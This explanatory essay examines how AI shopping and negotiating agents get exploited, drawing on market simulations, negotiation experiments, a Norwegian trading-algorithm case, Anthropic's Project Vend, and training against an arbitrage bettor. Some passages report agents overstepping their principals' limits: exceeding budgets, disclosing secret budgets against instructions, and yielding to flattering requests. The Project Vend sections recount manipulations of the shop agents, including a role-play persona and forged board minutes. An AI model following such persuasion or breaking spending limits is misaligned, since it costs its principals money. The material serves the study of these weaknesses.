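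The market has one platform and six sellers, whose products range in quality from 0.20 to 0.90. In each round, the platform decides how much weight to give quality and sellers' payments when ranking products. It also decides which products get a badge and whether to add a decoy, an option that makes another product look better. Each seller decides how much to pay for a prominent position and how aggressively to tailor its description to AI buyers.

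The buyer gives each product i a score

Uᵢ = α·qᵢ − β·pᵢ + Bᵢ

where qᵢ is the product's quality, pᵢ is its price, and α and β are the weights that the buyer places on them. Bᵢ adds up the effects of position, badge, description and decoy. The buyer then chooses with the same kind of probability formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their agents. A manipulative description raises a product's score more when the product is in a visible position.

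The platform and sellers learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate of what every available action will earn, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and then uses the result to update its estimate for the action it took.

Suppose the platform expects to earn 10 whether it ranks by quality or by payments. It tries ranking by payments and earns 14. If it moves its estimate for that option a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate rises to 10.4. This is now higher than the estimate for quality, so the platform usually ranks by payments again, and after 20 such rounds the estimate is about 13.5. (The full method also counts profits expected in later rounds.) The platform can learn this from profit alone, without representing the buyer's preference for the top of the page.

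Affonso ran each market for 20,000 rounds, measured the results over the last 40% of rounds, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Consumer surplus here means the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Average consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

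In the first case, the platform ranked products by quality and the sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions. When only the sellers learned, buyers gained because manipulation pushed them towards products they should have chosen anyway. The better sellers earned more on each sale, so they could afford to invest more in their descriptions, and the platform still put their products at the top.

Once the platform learned too, sellers could pay for a prominent position regardless of quality. When the platform took these payments into account in its ranking, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. Adding the separate effects of the platform and the sellers would give buyers a loss of 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4%. Buyers lost more than twice that, because the platform decided which products reached the positions where a manipulative description worked best.

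Affonso argues that the platform acts as a gatekeeper. With the ranking rule fixed, sellers' learning helped buyers even when payments had a weight of 0.67 in the ranking. When payments alone determined the ranking, sellers' learning reduced consumer surplus by 69.2%. Affonso describes this as an abrupt switch from help to harm, but the test included no weights between 0.67 and 1, so it can't show whether the harm appears suddenly or gradually.

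Most of the harm came from the buyer's preference for certain positions, which reduced consumer surplus by 29.4% even with every other bias removed. When only the response to descriptions remained, consumer surplus rose by 10.3%. Position has nothing to do with what the buyer receives, so the preference for it counts as incoherent when judged against product quality and price. The buyer makes a series of poor purchases rather than a cycle of trades, and the platform collects some of the proceeds from sellers.

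### What the simulated buyer leaves out

The buyer in Affonso's market is a formula, not a language model. Affonso chose its parameters to match measured biases, including those measured in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. The simulation is good evidence about what simple learners would do to a buyer with these biases. It is good evidence about how much real agents would lose only if the formula describes them well.

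Affonso set the strength of the position effect to match an estimate that position matters 8 to 10 times as much as differences in quality and price. This choice is doubtful because such a ratio depends on how different the products are. In the mock shop, a rating advantage of about a quarter of a star cancelled the top row's advantage for Claude Sonnet 4, and an eighth of a star did so for GPT-4.1. Position will usually determine the choice when products are nearly equal, but agents with those preferences would often avoid a much worse seller wherever it appeared on the page.

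Affonso also assumes that the biases are uniform, arguing that AI agents react to the same input in the same way across millions of purchases, whereas people differ. But in the mock shop, different models preferred different columns. With identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left position 37% of the time. If equal numbers of agents used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that position would still be the best, but would win only about 21% of purchases. The top row would win about 70%. A mixture of models makes a particular position less valuable to a seller, but it doesn't protect anyone from the models' shared preference for the top row. A platform that could recognise which model was visiting could also arrange the page to suit that model's preferences.

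The buyer also can't leave, because there is only one platform and the formula always results in a purchase. A real principal could send an agent to another shop, which would give the platform a reason to rank honestly. And nobody fixes the buyer during the 20,000 rounds, whereas a real developer could randomise the order of the products before the model saw them. The platform could then no longer sell position as an advantage with that agent.

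Affonso's simulation follows the chain from a flaw to coherence only as far as someone profiting from the flaw. It is built so that nobody notices the buyer's loss or responds to it, so exploitation pressure on the buyer is zero however much it loses. Affonso tested many changes to the assumptions, including eight learning methods, and only removing the biases eliminated the harm.

The way the platform learns could make the exploitation harder to notice in a real market too. A platform that had deliberately searched for flaws would have records of the search, but if it had only adjusted its ranking to increase revenue, its staff might not know it was exploiting a flaw and so couldn't report it to the developer. Affonso points out that competition authorities would also struggle, because they usually look for evidence that firms coordinated, and here there is none.

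### Strong models bargaining with weak ones

These markets used a simple learning rule or a rewritten description to take advantage of the agent. An AI negotiating live could do more, since it can ask questions and respond to the answers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when models of unequal ability negotiate with each other.

The researchers collected 100 real products, including phones, cars and houses. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated the price of a product over up to 30 rounds of messages. The researchers gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller the wholesale cost, which they had estimated with an AI model, and only the buyer its budget. They instructed the buyer to get the lowest price it could and the seller to make the most profit. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself,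 with 50 of the products and five budget levels.

Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of having a weaker agent by comparing 39 negotiations that each of seven model pairings had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Payment compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% higher |
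| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

A weak agent thus cost a seller much more than it cost a buyer. The table understates what sellers lost, because it compares prices, not profits. If a seller paid $80 for something that a strong agent would sell for $100, a price 14% lower would reduce the profit from $20 to $6. But the average payment was about $1.4 million, so the houses must have dominated the dollar comparisons, and the percentages might be quite different for headphones.

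Nothing in these results suggests that the strong model had found an inconsistency in the weak one. Each negotiation concerned one sale of one product. The agents couldn't trade the item back, so a cycle of trades was impossible, and the strong model couldn't try different offers on several copies of its opponent. It held out for better terms. The same is true of Anthropic's Project Deal, where the agents based on the stronger model also got better prices. In both experiments the weaker agent served its user poorly, but neither shows whether an AI counterparty would recognise incoherent preferences during a negotiation faster than a person would.

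Testing that would require a different design, in which the stronger agent meets the same opponent several times, offers swaps in both directions and records the replies. The agent would also need to be told that money pumps are allowed, since a model trained to negotiate politely might otherwise never try one.

### Agents that gave away or exceeded their budgets

Some agents in the experiment made mistakes that had little to do with their opponent's skill. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its principal's spending limit in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% of cases as a seller. The best models made each of these mistakes in less than 1% of cases. These are failures to follow instructions. An agent that pays $110 when its limit is $100 might have coherent preferences that give the limit too little weight. A spending cap enforced by the payment system would stop the purchase whether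 or not the agent's preferences were coherent.

Several weaker buyers also paid more than the retail price, even though they knew it, when the principal had set a budget 20% above retail. Zhu and colleagues read some of the conversations and found that the seller would ask early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer would reveal its budget, although its instructions were to avoid doing so unless necessary. The seller would then propose a price close to that amount, and the buyer would accept.

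Asking for the buyer's budget was the closest the sellers came to finding a weakness and using it. But this is an ordinary sales technique, and it works even on customers whose preferences are consistent. The buyer's mistake was to treat permission to spend $1,200 as a wish to spend it. A buyer that took the budget to be what the product was worth to its principal could coherently accept any price below it.

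Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with the smallest budgets got discounts nearly 9 percentage points larger than buyers with the largest budgets. They suggest that agents bargain less hard when they have more to spend. But the budget limit itself explains part of the difference. If a phone retails for $1,000, a buyer with $850 can only stay within budget by getting a discount of at least 15%, while a buyer with $1,200 can also complete deals at higher prices. The overpayments are better evidence that a generous budget makes an agent careless, because no rule forced the buyers to accept them.

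Buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5 7B, failed in a different way. They kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out. The principal lost no money to the seller but paid for the computation and got no phone.

### What an agent's questions reveal

An AI agent can reveal how much its principal would pay even if it never mentions money. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent shopped for wireless headphones by talking with a seller's agent for up to four turns. Some buyer agents had a description of the principal, such as a consultant who flies often and wants a dependable premium product. Others had only a maximum budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the principal would pay.

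The intended amounts ranged from $50 to $500. Each extra $100 in the intended amount raised the estimate by about $100 when the agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. The average error was $48 with a description and $92 with a budget.

Removing details such as the principal's job and lifestyle from the transcripts hardly helped. Each extra $100 still raised the estimate by $93. An agent acting for a frequent flyer asks about noise cancellation and doesn't object to a $40 difference in price, which is enough to place its principal in a price range. Alavi and Nozari conclude that a privacy instruction can't solve this, because the agent reveals the information by doing what the principal asked.

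Treating the intended amounts as true valuations is a problem because the researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular price level, and the estimating model had to recover that level. A real consultant might refuse to pay more than $80 for headphones. The experiment shows that a model can recognise the kind of customer an agent represents, but a seller could make costly mistakes by assuming that every customer of that kind will pay the same.

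The agent isn't incoherent here either. If a principal would pay $300 for headphones that normally sell for $200, a seller who knew this could ask $299, however coherent the agent was. Greater consistency could make the seller's estimate of what the principal would pay more accurate, if it made the agent's questions follow the principal's wishes more closely.

The seller's uncertainty gives the principal some protection. The estimates were off by $48 on average, so a seller who estimated $300 and asked for $299 would often ask for more than the principal was willing to pay and lose the sale. The seller in the experiment also did not use the estimates to set prices, so the result shows that the information leaked but not that anyone profited from it. If the same model represented many principals, a seller could compare its estimates with what those agents later bought and reduce the error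 over time, just as the shop could learn which position sold the most phone covers.

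## AI agents and trading programs that handled real money

The buyers in these simulations had no money to lose, so nobody had a reason to repair them, but a firm does have a reason to repair a program that loses its money. In 2007, two people trading over the internet worked out how to take money from an automated share dealer that Timber Hill, a unit of the broker Interactive Brokers, was running on the Oslo stock exchange. The program followed fixed rules and wouldn't count as an AI agent today, but what happened to it is closer to a money pump than anything customers have done to the language-model shopkeepers of the past two years.

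### Two day traders and an automated dealer

According to Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), Timber Hill's program offered to buy and sell the same shares all day, asking slightly more than it would pay so that the company could earn the difference. The program moved both prices after every trade, and in some rarely traded shares it did so no matter how many shares had changed hands. Two day traders who didn't know each other noticed this. The judgment doesn't name them, but Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

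An example with invented numbers shows how they used it. The program sells at 101 kroner, buys at 99, and raises both prices by 1 krone after each purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then 10 at 102, 10 at 103, 10 at 104 and 10 at 105. He has now paid 105,140 kroner for 1,040 shares, and the program will buy at 104. He sells half of his shares at 104, the program lowers its price by 1 krone, and he sells the other half at 103. He receives 107,640 kroner in total. The program has its original shares back and has lost 2,500 kroner.

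The small purchases made the scheme work. If the program had raised its prices in proportion to the number of shares bought, by 1 krone for every 1,000, the last 40 shares would have added only 0.04 kroner. The trader would have bought at 101 kroner and had to sell at about 100. Larsen and Veiby also ran the scheme in reverse. They sold shares first, pushed the price down with small sales, and then bought the shares back.

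This fits the definition of a money pump, and the traders needed no private information about the companies. It doesn't quite meet Gustafsson's requirement that the victim know the whole set-up in advance, because the program could not predict the next order. A dealer who raises his price after a purchase may also be acting sensibly, since the buyer might know something he doesn't. The program's mistake was to respond as strongly to a purchase of 10 shares as to one of 1,000, and to keep doing so. Expert witnesses told the court that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would have understood it and adjusted.

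The flaw was easy to find. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age. The charges against Veiby covered 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, with a gross gain of 243,000 kroner. Those against Larsen covered 30 instances and 156,442 kroner. At the exchange rate in Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm*, the gains total about $65,000, or $900 per instance, before brokerage fees. Veiby and Larsen sometimes lost money, because they had to complete the whole cycle within minutes, before another trader interfered.

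The two men's scheme involved three seldom-traded shares in which few other traders were active. *Robotsaken* ("the robot case"; Falkenberg Kjøde, 2010) reports that the exchange examined well over 100 instances, and that in most of them three of its members accounted for 80% to 90% of the trading. In a busier share, other buyers and sellers would have disturbed the prices that the two men were trying to create. In Laibson and Yariv's theory, competition also protects an incoherent chooser, but it does so through rivals who offer better terms.

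### Who noticed, and what Timber Hill changed

Warnings about the trading came from the exchange's monitoring software and from a bank, but the judgment mentions no complaint from Timber Hill, which bore the losses. The software flagged the trades several times from December 2007 onwards. The head of derivatives at the bank, DnB NOR Markets, also contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's own products. On 14 March 2008, the price of another share swung so much that the exchange halted trading.

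The firm eventually stopped the program from moving its prices after every trade regardless of size. The judgment gives no date, so it is unclear how many losses it took before the firm made the change. But the case includes every step from a flaw to a more coherent chooser: two people found the flaw and profited from it, others noticed, and the firm removed it instead of just limiting how much the program could lose.

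The judges disagreed about how the program differed from a human dealer. Judge Tønder, who dissented, argued that a human dealer would soon have realised that trading this way meant constant losses. The program couldn't correct itself, so the traders could carry on for months until the people responsible for it stepped in. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, pointed out that a firm might sensibly leave such a flaw alone if removing it would cost more than the flaw does. Losing to Larsen and Veiby would have been cheaper for Timber Hill if a better pricing rule had cost more than $65,000 to develop or had made its ordinary trades less profitable.

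Both arguments support parts of the theory. Chu and Chu's subjects stopped reversing their preferences after one or two rounds of losses, while the program repeated its mistake at least 72 times. A developer that compares the cost of a patch with its own share of the losses is making the calculation Webster described.

The law could also have weakened the pressure on Timber Hill. In 2010, a court in Oslo convicted both men of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two. *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), a presentation by the prosecutor, notes that all five judges thought the trades fell within the wording of the ban. The majority still acquitted, with some doubt, because the two men had traded openly and on a small scale, market professionals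 regarded their methods as acceptable, and the trades had led Timber Hill to remove an inefficiency from the market.

According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, the country's traders had come to see the pair as Robin Hood figures. If the court had imprisoned the pair, fewer people would have looked for flaws in trading programs, and firms would have had less reason to fix those flaws. But the ruling doesn't permit everyone to do the same, because a larger trader who misled other investors might well have lost.

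### A shopkeeper that couldn't refuse a discount

Someone had to place the right orders to make Timber Hill's program lose money, but a polite request can be enough to make a language model that runs a shop do so. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a fridge and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the chat program Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

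Anthropic reports that employees talked the agent into issuing many discount codes, and that many others then cited those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular in the office, the agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought many cubes to resell for less than it had paid.

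The cubes look like a case of missing information, but the discounts are closer to incoherence. One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent conceded the point and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. No fixed ranking of "discounts" and "no discounts" fits both decisions, unless something relevant changed in between.

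Perhaps the agent did have a stable aim, to please whoever was talking to it, but that wouldn't explain everything it did either. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests, and such an agent would be coherent but bad for the shop. Yet when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Buying the drink would have pleased the customer and made $85.

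Anthropic describes no customer who sold goods back to the shop, so nobody led the agent through a full cycle of trades. Customers didn't need a money pump because asking for a free cube was easier. The agent didn't reliably learn from its losses, which the shop's owners bore. It could keep notes, but the full history of the business was too long for the model to process at once, and Anthropic names learning and memory among the main difficulties.

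### What Anthropic and Andon Labs changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Some changes in this phase helped the agent make better decisions, and others only limited the damage from bad ones.

| Change | Effect | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 | More capable agent | Better judgement |
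| Display of what each item had cost | Fewer accidental sales at a loss | Better information |
| Compulsory checks before quoting a price or delivery time | Higher prices, longer waits, more realistic offers | Better judgement, imposed by a rule |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Less risk that a customer wouldn't pay | Safeguard |
| Still no direct access to payments | A person checked each purchase | Safeguard |
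| A second agent as "CEO" | Reviewed requests to be lenient with customers | Attempted safeguard |

Weeks in which the shops lost money largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the company kept adjusting the set-up and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic didn't train a new model for shopkeeping, so any improvement in the models came from general progress.

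The second agent, Seymour Cash, shows why blocking one kind of loss may not make an agent more consistent. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund costs the shop as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item, so the shop may have gained little overall. Seymour turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour.

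Seymour also ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. If ten copies of a model are unlikely to correct each other's forecasts because their errors are correlated, one copy should also be a poor supervisor of another. A simple program that blocked any sale below cost might have helped the shop more than Seymour did.

Employees kept finding new tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars for less than the market price, which they could have resold at a profit. Another employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. The changes made the agent much better at ordinary business, but it remained easy to mislead.

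### Seventy journalists

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions. One of them, Joanna Stern, described the test in an article that To Vima republished. The first version was strict while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another accused the agent of breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so it set every price to zero. Within days the agent had bought a PlayStation 5, which the newsroom returned, and a live fish. It had also given away nearly all its stock and was more than $1,000 in the red.

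The second version, with the newer model and Seymour in charge, refused price cuts for a while. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet vending machine produced forged board minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

This was fraud, and it isn't evidence of incoherence, because even an agent with consistent preferences would be right to give the stock away if it believed its owners wanted that. Instructions hidden in a web page also exploit an agent's trust and aren't evidence of incoherence either. The 140 messages are harder to classify, because they contained no evidence that the owners' wishes had changed, but they show more about persuasion than about preference cycles.

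The speed at which people found the agent's weaknesses is still informative. The agent had resisted a few people, but it gave way within days once 70 could try different approaches and see one another's successes in the chat. In the theory, a trader searches only if the profit exceeds the cost of searching, but these people expected to earn little and searched for fun. However, they were invited to do so, and the model had fewer safeguards than Anthropic's ordinary products, so strangers would probably take longer to find the weaknesses of an agent sold to the public.

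### Trading people's belongings

In Project Deal, Anthropic's marketplace for employees, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in real sales. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents of 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the items and exchanged them. All the agents in that run used Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence on how strong and weak models differed comes mainly from two other runs, which randomly assigned each person's agent either Opus or the smaller Haiku, and nobody carried out those deals.

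Anthropic estimates that for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. In the real run, each person bought about 2.7 items and sold about 2.7 on average. If the same gaps had applied to every deal, having a Haiku agent instead of an Opus one would have cost a person about $14 in total. The true effect might be smaller, since Opus agents may have been better at choosing which deals to pursue, and the estimate can't fully separate this from bargaining.

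A $14 loss matters to someone with a $100 budget, but these were bad bargains, like the sale of the broken bike. Anthropic didn't design the market to be adversarial, and it didn't report any agent buying an item and selling it back to the same owner at a higher price. A professional dealer with access to the market could have tried that with any of the more than 500 listed items.

Anthropic doesn't describe any fix made in response to the employees' losses, and nearly half of those asked said they would pay for such a service. Two of the four runs were visible on Slack during the experiment, so participants could compare some of their deals, but Anthropic didn't reveal until the end that the runs used different models.

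### Losing money without being exploited

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where Andon Labs gave Luna, a Claude-based agent, $100,000, a corporate card and two human employees. Luna chose its stock poorly. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop had two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles and no price tags.

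The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian-language article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month, to break even. Rent is $7,500 of that, and Andon Labs signed the three-year lease itself. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

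The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has had similar trouble. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

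These losses were larger than those most customers inflicted on Claudius, but the money went to landlords, suppliers and computing companies that provided what they had promised. The egg seller didn't know that the café had no stove. An owner has good reason to fix such mistakes, and could do so by giving the agent a list of the kitchen's equipment. The list would make the agent better informed but wouldn't make its choices more consistent, so the losses are not evidence of exploitation pressure.

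### How an exploited shopping agent could escape notice

The losses in these cases became public for reasons that wouldn't apply to most agents. Prosecutors took the Timber Hill traders to court, and Anthropic and Andon Labs ran their experiments to publish what went wrong. If a family's agent paid 50 cents too much for batteries, no one would hold a trial or publish a research report about it. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often agents sold to the public lose money to exploiters. Even if such losses never made the news, that could have several explanations, with different implications for the future.

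One explanation is that agents have had little freedom to lose money. In Project Vend, a person checked every purchase, and many shopping agents ask for approval before paying. If approval is what protects principals, losses should rise as people stop reading the requests. Project Deal removed approval and no exploitation was reported, but the agents there traded with the agents of friendly colleagues.

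Spending caps, by contrast, would limit the size of each loss but not the number of losses. If each principal's cap let a trader take at most $50, a trader who spent $20,000 looking for a flaw would need 400 victims to recover the cost. Finding 400 people who shared the flaw might be hopeless, because people's inconsistencies differ, but a trader might find 400 copies of one popular model in an afternoon. Caps therefore protect each principal well, but they protect principals as a group only if the flaw is rare.

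Losses could also be common but unrecorded. Timber Hill's trades passed through an exchange whose software monitored every order for unusual patterns, and it still took months for anyone to stop them. Online shops have no such shared monitor. Visa's two questions about a disputed purchase wouldn't catch a money pump, and a customer who hasn't noticed the loss won't dispute the purchase.

Finally, perhaps nobody has tried to exploit these agents yet because there is too little money in it. DoorDash and Uber have reported few orders from agents, and a seller earns far less from an overpriced phone cover than the $900 that Larsen and Veiby made per instance. Larsen and Veiby each found the flaw alone after watching a few trades, so people may start exploiting agents quickly once there is enough money to be made.

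Purchase records could help separate these explanations. A payment company could check whether agents pay more than people for the same item in the same week, and whether the difference grows when a shop rearranges its pages. If the difference appeared only among agents built on one model, that would suggest a shared flaw. The company could detect the difference even if every purchase stayed under its cap and no customer had complained.

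## Experiments in removing the flaws

Timber Hill fixed its trading program by changing one pricing rule. No single rule in a language model produces its inconsistent odds, so a developer has to retrain the model or put other software around it. Either change might make the agent coherent, or might remove one inconsistency and leave others that traders can exploit. Researchers have only recently begun to test which happens with models' stated probabilities, but Go programs have a longer history of attacks and repairs.

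### Penalties that reach zero only for coherent answers

To train incoherence out of a model, a developer needs a measure of it to minimize. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), by one of the two economists who tested models on stock returns, proposes three penalties. Each is based on a theorem that a set of answers meets certain conditions exactly when some probability distribution, some utility function or both could have produced it. If the penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. A developer can calculate the penalties without knowing the right answers, so it can invent as many questions as it likes.

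For probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit. For purchases, Andrews suggests an index that the economist Sydney Afriat introduced in 1973. The consumer in the earlier three-good example paid 11 for basket A when basket B cost 8, and later paid 9 for B when A cost 7. The index is found by ignoring any comparison in which the rejected basket cost more than a given share of what the consumer paid. The rejected baskets cost 73% and 78% of the chosen ones, so if the share is below 78%, we ignore the later comparison and the contradiction disappears. The index is this threshold, 0.78, and the penalty is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

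This index can miss a contradiction when a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem. The money pump index doesn't have the problem, but it can jump when a model changes its basket only slightly, which would make it awkward to train against.

The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model can buy rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. When both cost 50 cents, it buys more rain tickets than dry ones. When rain tickets fall to 40 cents and dry tickets rise to 60 cents, it buys more dry ones. The first choice suggests that the model assigns rain a higher probability than no rain. If so, it should still buy more rain tickets when they are cheaper. Assuming each extra dollar is worth no more to the model than the last, no single probability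 of rain fits both choices.

Andrews hasn't trained a model with any of these penalties. A penalty of zero also covers only the questions that the developer asked, so a model that passes the test for groceries could still fail it for hotel rooms. And coherence doesn't make a model's goals good. A grocery agent that spent its whole budget on salt every week would pass the purchase test, because its choices fit a utility function that counts only salt. Andrews therefore recommends adding the penalties to other kinds of training, which would have to teach the agent what its principal wants.

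### Two prices for the same claim

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models against a bettor who profits from their incoherence. The results are only a first indication of what such training can do, because the paper is a single-author preprint with no outside peer review and its largest model has 7 billion parameters.

The preprint also argues that next-word training itself can cause incoherence. Dragonevskiy's argument is about what happens when someone asks the same question in two ways, whereas the earlier objection to next-word predictors was that the probability of a word differs from the probability of an event.

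Suppose two authors write equal amounts of a model's training text. One always says a certain claim is true, and the other always says it is false. The first writes 70% of their text in a formal style, and the second writes 70% in a casual style, so a formal passage has a 70% chance of coming from the first author. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after a casual one. Suppose the model also trades tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true, at prices that match its probabilities. A trader can buy a ticket for 30 cents by asking casually, sell it back for 70 cents by asking formally, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More training text of the same kind won't fix this, because the model already predicts it perfectly.

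One could object that the model's behavior is reasonable, since style is evidence of who wrote a passage. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a person who questions a deployed model can choose any style, so the style is no evidence of whether the claim is true. The reply seems right. But the proof applies to a model that has only learned to predict text, and companies train their models further before selling them. The proof identifies a source of incoherence but doesn't show how much incoherence remains in a finished agent.

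Dragonevskiy then measured four small models. When all the questions had the same format, the median arbitrage profit was 0.024 or less. But when a bettor could trade between Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. The largest model's answers were almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but very incoherent about mountain heights and river lengths.

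This pattern fits the argument, but Dragonevskiy noticed it only after the planned measurement had found so little incoherence that the result met the project's criterion for stopping. The low figures within one format are also less reassuring than they look, because the largest model gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% on most questions, even those about invented people and places. Some of its coherence therefore came from being certain about things it couldn't know.

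### Training against a bettor

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters about many claims and their opposites, in both formats. A program worked out the most profitable bets against each pair of answers, and the training penalised the model for the bettor's profit. If the model gives a claim probability p and its opposite probability q, the bettor can guarantee

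|p + q − 1| / 2

per unit staked. A model that gave 80% to a claim and 50% to its opposite would lose 15 cents on every dollar of tickets. A comparison model learned the same facts without facing a bettor.

The median profit from claims and their opposites was 0.003 for the models that faced the bettor, about a hundredth of the 0.331 for the comparison models. But two of the four runs achieved this coherence by sacrificing accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that the collapsed models either gave everything a probability of 50% or gave confident answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

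A model that assigns 50% to every claim is coherent about a claim and its opposite, but not about every set of claims. If at most one of three claims can be true, a trader can sell the model a ticket on each that pays $1 if the claim is true. The trader collects $1.50 in total and pays out at most $1. Anyone who knows that a claim is true can also buy a ticket on it from the model for 50 cents and collect $1. A developer that tested only claims and their opposites would count this model as successfully repaired, even though the principal would lose money to both kinds of bettor.

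In later runs, Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, gave the bettor's profit less weight and kept the best version of the model from each run. These are the averages for ten runs with the bettor and ten without:

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with bettor and accuracy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a claim and its opposite (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
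| Profit from asking in two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The collapse mostly disappeared. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set, one missed it narrowly, and one was clearly worse. The models were also at least as accurate as those trained only on facts. But the training only reduced the profit a bettor could make by switching formats, which was still about 4 cents per dollar staked.

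A further test separated the effects of the two penalties. The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit from opposites from 0.282 to 0.118 but did not reduce the difference between formats. The rest of the improvement came from the bettor.

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but slightly more incoherent on both measures. A developer could therefore introduce new flaws while teaching an agent something useful, and would discover them only by testing.

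### How far the repair spreads

If training had only taught the models to answer particular questions, a trader could get around the repair by asking different ones. Dragonevskiy tested this with chains of comparisons, such as whether a model that thinks one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, also thinks the first is higher than the third. The bettor had never used these chains in training. The average profit from them was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone, and 0.0015 after training with the bettor. The repair therefore spread to a kind of question the bettor hadn't covered, although the model had seen the same relations in training.

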